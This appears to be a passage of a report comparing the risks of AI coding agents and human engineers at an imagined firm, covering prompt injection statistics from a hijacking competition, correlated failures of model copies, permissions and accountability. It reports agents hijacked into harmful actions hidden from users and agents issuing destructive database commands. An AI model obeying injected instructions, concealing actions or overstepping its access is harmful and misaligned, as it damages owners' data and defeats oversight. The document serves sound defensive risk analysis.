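Companies deter employees with the threat of dismissal or prosecution, which has no direct effect on an agent. This matters more for deliberate shortcuts than for accidents, which nobody plans. Pellow could rely partly on an engineer's fear of being caught taking a shortcut, but it has to enforce an agent's limits itself.

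### Prompt injection and phishing

People also follow instructions from strangers. In phishing, an attacker sends a message that appears to come from someone the victim trusts, usually to get a password or install harmful software. Companies test their staff with simulated phishing emails, and the median click rate across 8,395 such campaigns in Verizon's data was 1.4%.

The closest figures for agents come from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 invented scenarios. In one scenario, participants used a marketing email to try to make an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract as read. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the models, it was 2.51% in coding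 scenarios, which are the most like work on Pellow's systems.

It's tempting to conclude that a coding agent is about twice as gullible as an employee, but the two percentages measure different things:

| | Injection competition | Phishing simulations |
|---|---|---|
| One try | One attempt on one model | One message to one employee |
| Success | The agent takes a harmful action and, in most scenarios, hides it from the user | The employee clicks |
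| Preparation | The attacker sees the conversation, knows which action is needed and can practise | The sender usually gets no practice on that employee |
| Summary figure | All attempts combined | The median campaign |

A click is often only the first step in a phishing attack, because the employee may still notice something odd on the next page or the attacker may need a second proof of identity. A successful injection in the competition had already produced the harmful action, so the comparison with 1.4% makes the agents' rates look better than they are.

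However, the participants had advantages that would raise their success rates. They could see the conversation that led up to the attack, which a stranger emailing Pellow could not. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on what a single-turn attack can achieve, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Attackers who can adapt over several turns might do better, while newer models may resist more than the 2025 models tested. Gray Swan AI, which ran the competition, sells AI security testing, and several of the paper's authors work for companies whose models took part.

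Per-try rates also leave out the effect of repetition. If each of 100 employees has an independent 1.4% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%. An attacker who targets one agent can instead try many wordings. Participants eventually found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Those counts are more worrying than the per-try rates of 0.5% and 8.5% for an owner whose agent holds a powerful login, because an attacker needs only one success.

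Whether a person or an agent is easier to fool also depends on the trick. If a support ticket contained instructions to copy a private table into the reply, an engineer would almost certainly question them, while a model may follow them. But the engineer might give her password to a convincing caller who claimed to be from the help desk, a trick that can't reach an agent that only reads tickets. Verizon puts such live deception at 6% of breaches.

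### Speed and volume

A single destructive command runs equally fast whoever starts it. The GitLab command removed 300 GB before the engineer could stop it, and the S3 command needed only one wrong input. Agents are faster at the work before and after the command, such as finding a token, choosing an action and moving on to the next step. A person supervising an agent therefore has less time to notice a problem.

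An agent's speed also makes it easy to ask for more work. In an example with invented numbers, Pellow's engineers make 2,000 changes to production a year, and one in 1,000 causes serious damage. The company then gives the work to an agent whose changes cause serious damage one time in 4,000. Because changes are now easy to get, the company asks for ten times as many. The number that cause serious damage rises, on average, from two a year to five.

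| Who makes the changes | Changes a year | Damage per change | Expected incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Agent | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 |
| Engineers, if they made as many | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |

The agent is four times as reliable per change, yet Pellow has more than twice as many incidents. Incidents increase whenever the number of changes grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

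Error rates alone don't show whether Pellow is worse off, because that depends on what the extra changes were for. If all 20,000 changes were needed, the agent prevented 15 incidents. If the other 18,000 were small tidying jobs that nobody would have asked an engineer to do, Pellow has three more incidents a year for very little benefit.

### When copies fail together

Ten agents may all run on the same model, so something that misleads one can mislead them all. This is less likely with ten engineers, because their habits and gaps in knowledge differ.

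Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Pellow opens ten branches, each with its own bookings database, and every database needs the same awkward migration. Each database has a 5% chance of damage in all three of these arrangements:

- Ten engineers each migrate one database, and their mistakes are independent.
- Ten copies of a model do the work, and either all of them make the mistake or none does.
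- Ten copies do the work, and there is a 10% chance that the migration contains something confusing. If it does, each copy separately has a 50% chance of getting it wrong. Otherwise, none does.

| | At least one database damaged | Five or more | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent engineers | 40% | 0.006% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Identical mistakes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Shared weakness | 10% | 6.2% | 0.01% |

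In every row, an average of half a database is damaged. Pellow is more likely to have some damage with the engineers, but it is almost certain to keep most of its branches running. With the agents, it will usually have no damage, but there is a real chance that it will lose half the branches or more at once, which is much harder to survive, especially if the branches planned to cover for each other.

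Pellow can reduce this danger by migrating one database and checking it before starting the other nine. If the copies make identical mistakes, the first result predicts the rest. If they only share a weakness, the first migration would reveal the problem about half the time.

The evidence on shared failures comes from attacks rather than honest mistakes. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all the models in the competition. Attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked again on that model at least half the time, so copies tend to fail together, though not always. The third arrangement is therefore probably closer to reality than the second.

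Using models from different companies helps only partly. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that beat a much weaker model, Qwen3 VL 235B, never worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

People's mistakes aren't fully independent either, since any GitLab engineer who relied on the same incomplete instructions might have misread the hanging program. But Verizon's data contributors report that policy violations are usually concentrated in a small group of employees, whom a company can retrain or supervise. Replacing one copy of a model with another doesn't make the same mistakes less likely.

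### Restricting and testing each one

Pellow could restrict its agent to read-only access today without offending anyone. An engineer might object to the same limit, and she may need broad permissions when the website is down. GitLab's decision to focus on recovery rather than forbidding commands makes more sense for a small group of experts who handle emergencies than for an agent that only needs to count bookings.

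Companies are generally slow to remove permissions. Verizon found that fixing half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud accounts took almost eight months. It says cloud permissions are so detailed that staff under normal time pressure can hardly make informed decisions about least privilege. Agents get their roles from the same cloud systems, so they will probably collect unnecessary permissions too unless somebody sets each role up from scratch.

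An owner can also test an agent more thoroughly than any employee would tolerate. Before giving the agent any access to production, Pellow could have it run the same risky migration 200 times on test copies, with a misleading server name in half of them. The result may not hold after the vendor changes the model, so Pellow would have to repeat the test then. An engineer's habits change more slowly, but Pellow has to judge them from an interview and a few months of work.

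Some people also take data with them when they leave. Verizon says that a simple review of recent activity when somebody with sensitive access resigns has caught many breaches. When Pellow retires an agent, it can delete the agent's account and revoke its credentials, but it should still check which secrets were saved in session logs.

### Who is responsible when an agent uses a person's login?

If an agent uses an engineer's login, the database log shows her name beside every command, including those she never saw. Investigators also need the session log from the agent's harness to tell her actions from the agent's.

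In the case of the dropped tables in Salomon and colleagues, the reviewers used the agents' settings, the session records and the database's query logs together to establish that the deletions were harmless and intended. With the database log alone, they would have seen only that somebody with a developer's access had dropped tables in production.

A complete session log is better evidence than most people leave behind, because it records what the agent read as well as what it ran. But the GitLab engineer could explain that they had thought the server was the secondary. An agent's explanation of its own reasons is much less reliable, as the PocketOS "confession" illustrates. Salomon and colleagues also warn that some agents act through machines or services that nobody monitors, which may leave no useful record.

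Nobody can fire, fine or sue an agent, so responsibility falls on people and companies. Customers who lost their bookings would blame Pellow, whether a person or an agent had issued the command. Pellow's contracts and the local law would determine whether it could recover its costs from the agent's vendor or the hosting company.

Within Pellow, the owner of the login is the easiest person to blame but may not be the right one. Suppose she asked for a test in staging, a manager had told everyone to use the superuser login, and somebody else had turned off the approval prompts. All three contributed to the damage. Her responsibility would be clearer if the agent had only given advice. ITPro attributes a breach at Meta to human error because an engineer blindly followed an agent's advice. That engineer had a chance to refuse, but an agent that acts by itself may finish while its user is away.

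Salomon and colleagues suggest using the user's instructions, work tickets, company policy and any approved exceptions to work out what the agent had permission to do. They point out that approving a tool for an agent doesn't authorise everything the tool can do on every task. They would have somebody review an action that the records neither support nor contradict, instead of automatically calling it a violation.

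GitLab took a similar approach to its own accident. It kept asking why each failure had happened and found that nobody had tested the backups because nobody was responsible for them. The chief executive apologised personally, and the company decided to leave engineers' names out of future public notes. If an agent deleted Pellow's bookings under an engineer's login, it would be more useful to ask why the superuser password was in the project's settings than to discipline the engineer.
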